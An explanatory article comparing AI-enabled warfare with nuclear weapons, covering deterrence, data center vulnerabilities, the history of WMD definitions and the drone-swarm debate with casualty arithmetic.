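# AI-enabled warfare compared with nuclear weapons: destructive power, escalation and attacks on data centers

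## What nuclear weapons do, what AI does in war, and the rules on targets

AI-enabled warfare is the use of artificial intelligence to find and rank targets, steer weapons, or break into an enemy's computer networks. Strategists, lawyers and AI researchers often compare it with nuclear weapons. The comparison matters because a government that thinks a rival's AI is as dangerous as its warheads may respond to both in the same way, which could include attacking the data centers where the AI runs.

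People who compare AI-enabled warfare with nuclear weapons can mean three things. They may mean that AI-enabled weapons can kill on a nuclear scale, or that AI could undo nuclear deterrence by helping one state destroy another's nuclear weapons before anyone can fire them. Or they may mean that the most advanced AI would give its owner such a decisive advantage over every other state that rivals would go to war to prevent it.

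Each claim needs different evidence. The claim about killing depends on how many people such weapons have killed, how many weapons one attacker could launch, and what share would get through. That evidence doesn't bear on the claim about deterrence, which depends on whether sensors and software can locate nearly all hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers at the same time. A system that could do this would be extremely dangerous even if it never killed anyone itself. The claim about decisive advantage is a forecast that no battle fought so far can settle. It depends on how fast AI will improve, how quickly the improvement turns into military power, and how far behind the runner-up would be.

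### The nuclear yardstick

On August 6, 1945, one US bomber dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The US Department of Energy's *The Atomic Bombing of Hiroshima* puts the bomb's yield, the amount of TNT that would release the same energy, at 15 kilotons (15,000 tons). *A Brief Description* (2014), from the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, the Japanese-American institute that studies the survivors, puts it at 16 kilotons. About half of the energy went into blast, 35 percent into heat and 15 percent into radiation. The blast wrecked wooden houses up to 2 kilometers away, and the heat burned exposed skin up to 3.5 kilometers away. Small fires all over the city merged into a firestorm that covered 4.4 square miles and killed most of the people who could not walk away from it. Deaths from radiation sickness peaked three to four weeks after the bombing.

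Nobody knows exactly how many people died. The Department of Energy estimates that about 70,000 died at first and probably over 100,000 by the end of 1945. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation estimates more than 110,000 by then. The City of Hiroshima's *The Atomic Bombing and the Spirit of Hiroshima* gives about 140,000, and the city elsewhere adds a margin of 10,000 either way. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because "over 100,000" and "more than 110,000" are minimums. The city estimates that about 350,000 people were there that morning, so by its figures about two in five were dead by the end of the year.

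Modern warheads are much more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that the most common US warhead, carried on submarine-launched missiles, has a yield of 90 kilotons. Land-based US missiles carry warheads of 300 or 335 kilotons, and the most powerful warhead on any US missile has a yield of 455 kilotons. These yields are roughly six to thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The damaged area grows more slowly than the yield because blast spreads through a volume. The radius of a given level of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area grows with the square of that radius, so thirty times the yield flattens about ten times the area. The nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including about 9,745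 in stockpiles for potential use.

Four properties of these weapons matter for the comparison with AI.

A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, without a large force or follow-up attacks. In August 1945, US aircraft dropped leaflets over Japan that equated the new bomb with the loads of 2,000 B-29 bombers. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study of whether the United States could stop long-range missiles, estimates that one warhead over a major US city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble. If the Hiroshima damage is scaled up as above, blast alone from any warhead now on a US missile would not destroy that large an area, so the estimate presumably includes fire or assumes a bigger bomb.

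The destruction also comes within minutes of launch. A missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command. At Hiroshima, the blast wave took 4.5 seconds to travel 2 kilometers.

There is very little defense against nuclear missiles. The United States has spent about $400 billion over more than 65 years on defenses against ballistic missiles, and the American Physical Society concludes that no system so far has proved effective against realistic attacks with intercontinental missiles. Interception is difficult in every phase of the flight. The rocket burns for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor would have to be waiting close to the launch site. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to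 30 minutes among pieces of the rocket and any countermeasures the attacker has released. The last phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, lasts less than a minute, so only interceptors stationed right next to the target have a chance of stopping it.

The study considered only one North Korean missile, or ten in quick succession, and still projected that US capabilities would remain low for 15 years. Russian and Chinese forces would be harder to stop. A defense against nuclear weapons has to be almost perfect to be useful. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead, the chance that it stops all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Shooting down nine out of ten small drones is a good result by comparison, because the tenth hits only a vehicle or a house.

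Of a nuclear weapon's effects, lasting contamination depends most on how the attacker uses the weapon. The Hiroshima bomb exploded about 600 meters up. Its neutrons made soil and building metal radioactive, but most of that radioactivity died away within days, and some trains were running again by August 8. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) that a ground burst contaminates far more land because the fireball scoops up earth, irradiates it and drops it as fallout. The Office judged fallout from air bursts alone to be trivial next to the other consequences of an attack. Buried missile silos are a target for ground bursts, so a war that began with attacks on silos would contaminate much more land than the bombing of Hiroshima did. The lasting harm at Hiroshima was to people, and in 2014 the Radiation Effects Research Foundation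 expected to need up to 30 more years to finish following the survivors.

### Deterrence, second strike and counterforce

Deterrence means keeping an enemy from attacking by making sure it would lose more than it could gain. Nuclear-armed states deter each other by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to carry it out. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike a second-strike capability. Counterforce works against that capability by attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Some scholars add a moral restraint to deterrence, the nuclear taboo, which is the shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is unacceptable whatever their military value.

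Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy because an attacker has to find them first. A US missile submarine has room for 20 missiles, and Kristensen and Korda estimate an average load of four to five warheads on each, or 80 to 100 warheads on a boat carrying all 20. If a state has five such submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of sinking each one, the probability of sinking all five is 0.9⁵, about 59 percent. That leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one boat survives and fires, which is too great a risk for any sane government to accept.

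This reassuring result holds only if the five hunts are independent of each other. A new detection method that worked against one submarine would probably work against all of them, and the chance of sinking the whole fleet would then be close to the chance of sinking a single boat. For this reason, a general advance in sensing or in the analysis of sensor data worries strategists more than a better torpedo does.

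The enemy knows where land-based missile silos are, so a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them before an attack arrives. The US president, who alone can order a launch, would have less than 10 minutes to review the warning and the options and decide, according to analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service. Silo-based missiles could launch about two minutes after their crews received the order, and nobody could call them back. Critics of this arrangement point to false warnings during the Cold War, any of which could have started a nuclear war if a president had acted on it. Defenders reply that a president can always wait, because bombers can take off early, submarine missiles might survive, and no adviser would now read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack.

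Both sides accept that leaders have little time to decide, and the number of states in this position may be growing. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. They also report a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and that a command center can receive the alert within three to four minutes. Escalation is an increase in the intensity, means or geographic scope of a conflict. Short warning times raise the risk of it because a leader who expects to lose weapons by waiting has a reason to use them.

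### What AI does in war, and where it runs

An AI model is a large file of numbers. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers using examples, which for the largest models takes many thousands of chips and weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less compute (processing capacity, which for AI comes mostly from specialized chips), and anyone who has the file can copy it to another machine. Where developers trained a model and where it runs are therefore separate questions.

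Decision-support systems propose or rank targets, and people decide whether to attack them. The systems take in drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted calls or phone locations. A model picks out objects or people that resemble examples analysts have labeled, software ranks them, and an officer approves or rejects each one. Searching large stores of data from many sensors requires servers, which may be in a commercial cloud, a government data center, or a few cabinets at a headquarters. If the servers are far away, losing the building or the cable to it can stop the work, unless the army has a copy of the data and software elsewhere.

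Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, mostly carry their own computers, by contrast. In a typical design, a camera takes a picture, a small model locates the target in it, and the steering corrects the course, many times a second. The model can be small because its task is narrow. A link to a distant server would add delay, and the enemy could jam it. Avoiding jamming is a large part of why armies want autonomy. Drone swarms, in which many drones coordinate with one another instead of being steered one by one, can work in a similar way, with short-range radio between the drones. Engineers train the model in a data center beforehand and retrain it there when the enemy changes its camouflage, so bombing the data center during a raid would not stop the drones already in the air.

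Cyber operations depend only partly on data centers. AI helps operators search software for flaws, write code that exploits them and find a way through the victim's network. The most capable models are too large for an ordinary computer, so operators usually reach them over the internet, in a data center that may be on another continent. The malicious code runs on the victim's machines and can keep running after the operator loses the connection to the model.

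Nuclear forces also use AI, though apparently only modestly. Kristensen and Korda write that it already contributes to many command and communication systems, and that its main role is assumed to be in maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, not in decisions to launch. This remains an assumption because the systems are so secret.

The claims about mass killing and decisive advantage concern different technology. Mass killing by drones would depend on cheap weapons with onboard chips. A decisive advantage, if one is possible, would come from the largest AI models, which need data centers that are among the largest buildings in the world.

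### Inside a data center

A data center is a building full of servers, with power equipment and cooling, that stores data and runs software for many users. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, count more than ten thousand worldwide. Data centers look like warehouses from outside, and the servers inside stand in tall cabinets called racks. Electricity comes from the local grid, with batteries to cover short interruptions and diesel or gas generators for longer ones. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, which the cooling system must remove continuously. An attacker can therefore target the transformers, generators and cooling equipment as well as the servers. This equipment often stands outside or on the roof, and servers have to shut down without cooling.

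A cloud site rents out storage and general computing to thousands of customers, such as banks, shops and ministries. Its servers use ordinary processors, and one rack draws 5 to 15 kilowatts. A conventional data center may need about 20 megawatts, as much as 15,000 to 20,000 American homes. The big cloud companies' sites are larger. Cloud companies commonly spread a region's work over several buildings, so customers who pay for a spare copy can keep operating if one building fails.

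An AI training site packs in as many specialized chips as possible and connects them to work on one model. Racks of these chips draw 30 to 250 kilowatts each, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and those above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling. Many older buildings cannot take such equipment without reconstruction, which limits how easily the owner of a wrecked training site could move its work into ordinary data centers nearby. But the two types of site overlap. Many now house both specialized and ordinary chips, and a site built for training can also run finished models for the public.

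| Site | Computing power in November 2026 (megawatts) | Planned (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for the AI company Anthropic) | 1,037 | 1,925 by 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (Elon Musk's company xAI) | 946 | 1,531 by 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT) | 824 | not among the five largest plans |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | not among the three largest | 2,263 by 2028 |

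These figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The estimates cover only the computing hardware. With cooling and other losses, a site run by a company like Amazon needs about 1.2 times as much power at its peak, or about 1,240 megawatts for New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle's computing hardware, that range is about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the top three sites could easily be wrong.

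Vogt and Kollars write that a training cluster of over 100,000 chips requires "150,000 megawatts", evidently a slip for about 150 megawatts. The printed figure equals 150 gigawatts, more than the 100 gigawatts by which they expect all the world's data centers together to grow by 2030. Help Net Security reports an older estimate for New Carlisle of 751 megawatts for about 471,000 processors, or about 160 megawatts per 100,000, which confirms the smaller number. Vogt and Kollars also list campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts in Montana, Utah and Texas. These are several times larger than any site in Epoch AI's ranking, which includes planned sites only once construction has started and completion is reasonably likely.

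The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Losing one might set its owner back by roughly that long, if replacement chips were available and nobody attacked the new building.

### The rules on targets

The laws of war restrict what an attacker may hit, whether with a missile, a drone swarm or a hostile computer program. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack on even a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, whatever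 the outcome. Precaution requires attackers to check what the target is, choose the weapon and time that spare civilians most, warn civilians where circumstances allow, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to dual-use objects, such as a data center that serves both a bank and an army. The rules also apply to nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service thinks that if a US president ordered a nuclear launch that looked unlawful, it is more likely that officers would consult and the president would change the order than that the military would refuse to carry it out.

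## 1948 to 2012: conventional weapons said to rival nuclear ones

People began to expect non-nuclear weapons as terrible as the atomic bomb almost as soon as the bomb existed. Soviet marshals thought in the 1980s that such weapons were close, and Vladimir Putin said much the same in 2012. The weapons they had in mind depended on sensors and computers, though none of them was talking about AI.

### The UN definition

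In 1948 the Commission for Conventional Armaments, a UN body under the Security Council, had to decide which weapons it covered and which were too terrible to count as conventional. According to Time, US adviser Franklin Lindsay proposed defining those too terrible to count as conventional by scale, as anything that could destroy life and property like a plague, flood, famine or earthquake.

The commission instead chose an open-ended list. Its resolution of August 12, 1948 defined weapons of mass destruction (WMD) as atomic explosives, weapons that spread radioactive material, lethal chemical or biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or to anything else on the list. The last clause reflected a realization that research might produce such weapons, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs explained in *New weapons of mass destruction*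 (1977).

The General Assembly took up the definition again in 1977, during a dispute over how to deal with weapons that had not yet been invented. The UN General Assembly committee report *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (1977) contains two rival drafts. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a treaty that would ban new types of WMD in advance. Britain and a mostly Western group preferred to keep watch and consider a ban on each specific weapon once it was identified. The General Assembly adopted their draft, which reaffirmed the 1948 definition, as resolution 32/84 B on December 12, 1977, by 102 votes to 1, with 28 abstentions.

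The definition sets a low bar for what counts as a WMD. It lists chemical weapons by name, so they qualify however few people they kill. New weapons qualify by their effect, but the text sets no minimum number of deaths or area affected. Their effect can be compared with that of any weapon on the list, so a new weapon about as deadly as nerve gas would qualify even if it were far less destructive than a nuclear bomb. This allows Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, and Viveros Álvarez, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, to apply the clause to drone swarms. The label can have legal consequences, because the treaties that ban WMD from space and the seabed do not define the term.

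### Ogarkov's argument

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977. Mary FitzGerald of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research institute, studied his writings in *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (1986). She shows that his reasoning started from the nuclear stalemate. Both superpowers had so many warheads, based in so many ways, that neither could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. He also dismissed limited nuclear war as a fantasy, because any use of nuclear weapons would lead to the use of the whole arsenal. Winning a war therefore required other weapons.

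In an interview in the army newspaper *Red Star* on May 9, 1984, Ogarkov described rapid changes in conventional arms. In the US government's translation, which Watts (2011) quotes in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, he said these changes were bringing conventional weapons "closer, so to speak, to weapons of mass destruction in terms of effectiveness". FitzGerald translated the phrase as "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction", which is a stronger claim, since conventional weapons could be "closer" and still be far less effective.

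The government translation also includes Ogarkov's estimate that the gain was at least tenfold. He must have meant something other than explosive power by "effectiveness", because a tenfold gain would raise a one-ton bomb only to ten tons, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tons. The weapons he was describing make his meaning fairly clear.

Soviet theorists called such a system a reconnaissance-strike complex. It used a sensor that could watch a large area, such as Pave Mover, an American airborne radar that could pick out moving vehicles. A computerized command system turned the radar's detections into targets and assigned weapons to them. A long-range missile then released small guided munitions over the target. If this happened quickly enough, the missile would arrive while a tank column was still where the radar had detected it. Armies already had sensors, headquarters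 and missiles, so the novelty was mostly in connecting them and in the time this saved.

A precise weapon can replace a powerful one against a target whose position is known. By the cube-root rule for blast, a 1,000-ton nuclear warhead that lands 300 meters from a bunker produces about the same peak pressure there as a one-ton bomb that lands 30 meters away, though the larger blast lasts longer. A tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore raises the peak pressure at the target about as much as a thousandfold increase in yield.

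But this equivalence holds only for the bunker. The nuclear warhead exerts at least that pressure on everything within 300 meters, an area 100 times as large as the one the bomb affects. An attacker would need about 100 accurate bombs, and the position of every bunker, to do the same to 100 bunkers scattered over that area. Precision weapons could thus equal nuclear ones in *military effectiveness*, meaning the ability to destroy the targets a commander cares about, while destroying a tiny fraction of the area. They also depend more on information than a bomb dropped on a city does, because the missile misses if the enemy jams the radar, cuts the link or moves the tanks.

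Some of Ogarkov's colleagues made the comparison more carefully than he did. FitzGerald quotes Marshal Petrov, who argued in 1983 that new conventional weapons could perform certain tasks that had previously required nuclear arms. This comparison by task is plausible. Marshal Kulikov's claim in early 1984 that the new weapons approximated tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in "destructive force" is much harder to defend.

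Ogarkov sometimes went further. In 1983 he wrote that technology was making it possible to wipe out all life over enormous areas even in a non-nuclear war, especially with future weapons "based on new physical principles", a phrase Soviet officers used for lasers and particle beams, among other things. Precision missiles could not do this, so the Soviet literature was making two different claims when it compared conventional weapons with nuclear ones.

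There are reasons to discount both. FitzGerald describes Ogarkov as actively lobbying for new technology, which gave him an incentive to make it sound decisive. Soviet officers also often wrote about American programs as a way of discussing their own plans. Still, the Pentagon eventually accepted much of what they said about precision weapons. American technology was ahead, but US officials took almost a decade to accept the Soviet view that the technology would change the character of war, according to *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*.

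### The Gulf War and Putin's article

In 1991 a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, and television audiences watched guided bombs fly into buildings. The war seemed to demonstrate Ogarkov's idea, because the coalition had stealth aircraft, laser-guided bombs and JSTARS, an airborne radar that tracked vehicles on the ground.

Watts reports more modest figures. About 92 percent of the more than 230,000 munitions in the air campaign were unguided. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later estimated that guided munitions had been 12 to 20 times as effective as unguided ones per target destroyed. If this ratio held for the whole campaign, the 18,000 or so guided munitions destroyed at least as many targets as all the unguided ones.

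Ogarkov's estimate of a tenfold increase was therefore about right, at least against Iraq, but such an increase still left conventional weapons far short of nuclear ones. American leaflets in 1945 had equated one atomic bomb with the loads of 2,000 bombers, and the air campaign of 1991 took around six weeks. The two ratios measure different things, but that is unlikely to account for a hundredfold gap.

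Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had taken the Soviet theorists seriously early on, was also cautious. He compared the Gulf War to the Battle of Cambrai in 1917, where British tanks broke through German lines but could not hold the ground. He thought the US military of 1993 was about as far into this revolution as the armies of 1922 had been into the one that produced the Blitzkrieg. He also noted that Iraq could not shoot back with the same kind of weapons. Watts agrees that nobody can know what mature precision warfare looks like until two forces capable of it fight each other. The political scientist Stephen Biddle went further and denied that there had been any revolution in conventional warfare since 1918. Watts objects that Biddle could say this only by leaving out nuclear weapons, which suggests that no conventional change matched the nuclear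 revolution.

*Impact of the RMA on Russian Military Affairs*, a study written after the Soviet collapse, reports that Russian officers had come to regard information technologies as comparable in effect to weapons of mass destruction.

In February 2012 Putin, then prime minister and about to return to the presidency, brought the idea to a general audience in an article on national security in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. He predicted that long-range precision weapons would increasingly decide wars, including global ones. In the longer term, he expected weapons based on new physical principles, such as beam, geophysical, genetic and "psychophysical" weapons. He wrote that such systems would achieve results comparable to those of nuclear weapons but be more acceptable politically and militarily, so the nuclear balance would gradually matter less.

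Putin made both of Ogarkov's claims in this article but gave no evidence for the second. He also promised the armed forces more than 400 new intercontinental missiles over the following decade, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that nuclear weapons were becoming obsolete. His remark about acceptability is the most interesting, because it is not obvious why one weapon should be more acceptable than another that achieves the same results.

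### Why the line held

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who want to keep a war limited can rarely negotiate the limits, so they have to settle on ones that each expects the other to recognize. A good limit, such as a river or a national border, is conspicuous and has no natural halfway point. "No nuclear weapons" is such a limit, but a five-kiloton cap would not be, because nobody could reliably measure yields during a battle and there is no particular reason to allow five kilotons but not six.

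Schelling thought that nuclear weapons were different mainly because everyone had come to believe they were, rather than because of physics, and that each year without nuclear use strengthened the belief. Some nuclear and conventional weapons have similar explosive power. The smallest US nuclear warhead, which soldiers could fire from a large recoilless gun called the Davy Crockett, had a yield of 10 or 20 tons of TNT. The MOAB, a conventional bomb that the United States built in 2003, has a yield of about 11 tons, although it does not emit the deadly radiation that the nuclear warhead does.

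American leaders have not always welcomed the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. In 1964 President Johnson insisted there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral taboo also restrains countries from using nuclear weapons. Her main evidence is that the United States did not use them against enemies that could not have responded in kind, such as North Vietnam and Iraq. Fear of retaliation explains this poorly, especially for Iraq in 1991. She uses official deliberations to trace how US leaders came to regard nuclear use as something a civilized country does not do. By concentrating horror on one kind of weapon, the taboo can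 also make equally destructive conventional attacks seem ordinary.

The Gulf War is a contested case for her. Colin Powell, then the top US military officer, recalled in his memoirs that he had ordered a study of nuclear options. It found that seriously damaging a single armored division spread over the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. A leader who read such a study could decide against them without any taboo, because guided bombs were the better tool. If Ogarkov was right about precision, this should be true more and more often, which would make the absence of nuclear use increasingly weak evidence of moral restraint.

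### Testing the taboo

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to separate the morality of using nuclear weapons from their usefulness. They gave a sample of Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. In the story, US military leaders expected a nuclear strike on the laboratory to kill about as many civilians as a conventional one. The researchers kept the nuclear strike's chance of success at 90 percent and randomly varied the conventional strike's.

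When both strikes had a 90 percent chance of success, only about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent, about half did. Even with equal chances, nearly half said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike. A taboo in the strict sense should not give way so easily to a better success rate. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly worried about setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies, a concern much closer to Schelling's reasoning than to moral revulsion.

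Sagan and Valentino then tested a harsher scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Respondents chose between continuing a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and bombing an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 percent preferred the bombing when it was nuclear and would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent preferred it when it was nuclear and would kill two million. When the bombing was conventional and would kill 100,000, about 67 percent preferred it. The two attacks that would kill 100,000 differed only in the type of weapon, so the nuclear label itself reduced support by about 11 percentage points. That effect is small, and smaller than most people who talk about a nuclear taboo would have guessed.

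These experiments surveyed the public, whereas Tannenwald's evidence is about officials, who have to live with the consequences. They also gave respondents exact odds of success, which no president would have. But they do count against her argument that fear of public outrage helped restrain presidents. They weaken Schelling's argument much less, because his boundary needs only a shared expectation that crossing it would be dangerous.

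### What puts a weapon on the nuclear side

A weapon can resemble a nuclear weapon in what it does or in how governments treat its use, but not necessarily in both. On the night of March 9, 1945, about 280 US bombers burned down some 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people, a death toll in the same range as Hiroshima's. Incendiary bombs are still classed as conventional weapons. The Davy Crockett nuclear weapon could not have destroyed a small town, but firing it at Soviet troops would have been nuclear war.

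The Tokyo raid shows that the death toll is too crude a test of whether a weapon is physically comparable to a nuclear one, since almost any weapon can kill 100,000 people if an army uses enough of it for long enough. A better test is how much force and time the killing takes, and how much of the attack a defender can stop. Tokyo took hundreds of aircraft and several hours over a city with weak defenses, and each further city would have taken another such raid. A weapon would be comparable to a nuclear one if a small force, acting on a single order, could use it to destroy a city within minutes or hours, even if defenders stopped most of the attack. Ogarkov's missiles fail this test because, although they were good at destroying tanks and bunkers, they needed a separate aim point for each one.

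The political comparison depends on whether other governments can tell that someone has crossed a line. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Poison gas is less so, but "no gas" is a simple rule, and the use of chemical weapons matters to people apart from the number killed. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 percent of Americans favored military intervention in Syria, where conventional weapons were killing tens of thousands of people, but 63 percent favored it if the government used chemical weapons on its civilians. Governments never drew such a line for precision weapons. A guided bomb explodes like an unguided one, armies had used both for decades before anyone proposed treating them differently, and there was no obvious point at which weapons would have become too accurate.

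## 2017 to 2026: drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Governments never restricted precision weapons as a class, but by 2017 campaigners were asking them to restrict weapons that choose their own targets. That year the AI researcher Stuart Russell showed diplomats a short film called *Slaughterbots* at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In the film, tiny drones with explosive charges recognize people's faces, fly at them and kill them. The drones assassinate activists and politicians, and their manufacturer boasts that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city, according to an article for the Modern War Institute. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, put the film online, where it had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

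Russell said autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". An army that wants to shoot 100,000 people, he argued, needs thousands of soldiers, and it has to feed them, transport them and persuade them to do it. Drones that each need a pilot have much the same problem. If every drone picks its own target, a few people can start the attack, and its size depends only on how many drones they can buy and bring within range.

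### Kallenborn's case

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research center, Kallenborn (2020) asks whether Russell was right. He counts drones as a swarm only if they coordinate with each other. The thousand drones that drew moving pictures in the sky for the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm, because they followed a script and did not communicate. A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm either, and Kallenborn calls them "drones en masse".

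He thinks the UN definition of WMD sets too low a bar to settle the matter. An assassin once killed one man with a pellet of the toxin ricin, and a handgun would count as a WMD if its destructive power were compared with that. He instead identifies three reasons people treat WMD differently from other weapons: they can kill on a huge scale, they can't spare civilians, and they kill by unusual means such as disease or radiation. Drones with bombs kill by ordinary means, but he argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms still belong with WMD because they share the other two properties. He never really explains why two of the three are enough.

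Kallenborn argues that a swarm can pass any threshold of scale, because its owner can always add drones. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. In a later article, Kallenborn suggested a rule of thumb that a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction if it has 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as one M67 hand grenade. An M67 contains about 180 grams, so the whole swarm would carry about 180 kilograms, less than half as much as one standard 2,000-pound bomb. The swarm would be deadlier only because it could deliver each charge to a person, the same substitution of precision for power that Ogarkov described.

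The argument about thresholds also applies to rifles in large enough numbers. Russell's point about manpower distinguishes the two, because using more rifles takes more people to fire them, while a fully autonomous swarm might grow without more operators.

His argument about civilians starts with how hard it is to recognize a lawful target. Software would have to tell a rifle from a rake through smoke or rain. It would then have to recognize when a man with a rifle is a farmer, or a soldier too badly wounded to fight. Some autonomous weapons avoid the problem by staying in one place, such as South Korea's automated gun turrets in the demilitarized zone on its northern border, where hardly any civilians go. A turret on wheels could follow a target into a village. A swarm adds the danger that one drone mistakes a convoy of refugees for troops and passes the mistake to all the others.

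Kallenborn nevertheless concludes that swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent. A deterrent has to work reliably against an enemy who knows it is coming, and there are many ways to stop drones. Defenders can shoot them with machine guns, burn out their electronics with microwaves, jam the links between them or hang up nets. One inventory he cites lists 537 anti-drone systems on the market. Swarms are also hard to hide because they need many drones to be dangerous, and many drones are loud and visible. He thinks they would work best against people who have no defenses, such as infantry in the open or crowds of civilians. He also warns that a genocidal government could program them to look for ethnic features.

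His claim is narrower than the WMD label may suggest. He places swarms alongside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps the smallest nuclear weapons. He does not expect them to match a bomb that can destroy a city.

### The arithmetic of a massacre

Suppose an attacker wants to kill 100,000 people, roughly the toll at Hiroshima or Tokyo, and each drone that gets through kills one person. The number of drones needed is 100,000 divided by the share that get through. In the table, each drone is assumed to weigh 2 kilograms with its charge and to cost $500, a typical price for a small attack drone in Ukraine.

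| Share of drones that succeed | Drones needed | Weight (metric tons) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 133,000 | 270 | $67 million |
| 40 percent | 250,000 | 500 | $125 million |
| 10 percent | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | $500 million |

The salesman in *Slaughterbots* was exaggerating, at least at these prices. His $25 million would buy 50,000 drones, which would kill 20,000 people at a 40 percent success rate. Killing half of a city the size of wartime Hiroshima for that money would require drones that cost about $140 each and never fail.

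The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 metric tons. A drone attack with the same death toll would weigh over 100 times as much at a 40 percent success rate, and over 400 times as much at 10 percent. This is closer to the Tokyo raid, in which bombers dropped roughly 1,500 metric tons of incendiaries, a weight within the range in the table. A swarm would therefore kill about as many people per ton as firebombing, though delivering it would take far fewer people.

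A drone attack on a city would also have to start from nearby. Small attack drones fly for perhaps 15 minutes, so the attacker has to bring them to the edge of the city or load them onto something larger. If each packaged drone takes up 20 liters, 250,000 drones fill about 75 forty-foot shipping containers and a million fill about 300. With 100 launch sites each releasing one drone per second, launching 250,000 drones takes 42 minutes and launching a million takes almost three hours. That would be very fast for a conventional attack, but people would have time to run indoors after the first explosions, which they would not have in a nuclear blast, and the drones' success rate would fall from then on.

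The table also assumes that no two drones target the same person. If *n* drones get through and each selects a target at random from *M* people, the expected number of deaths is about *M*(1 − e^(−*n*/*M*)). In a city of 350,000 people, 100,000 deaths would then require about 118,000 successful drones, and killing half the city would require about 243,000 instead of 175,000. Drones that shared their target selections would avoid most of this duplication, but that would change the total number of drones needed by less than a plausible change in the success rate would.

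### What drones have done in Ukraine

In 2020 Kallenborn could find only one real mass drone attack, in January 2018, when rebels in Syria sent 13 drones made of plywood and tape against two Russian bases. Russia said it stopped them all, the rebels claimed to have destroyed an air-defense launcher, and no independent source confirmed either account. The war in Ukraine has since produced much better evidence about such attacks.

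Supply is no longer an obstacle for a state at war. In March 2025 Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones that year. A pilot steers these small aircraft into a target while watching through the drone's camera. At the planned rate, Ukraine would buy 250,000 drones in about three weeks. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024.

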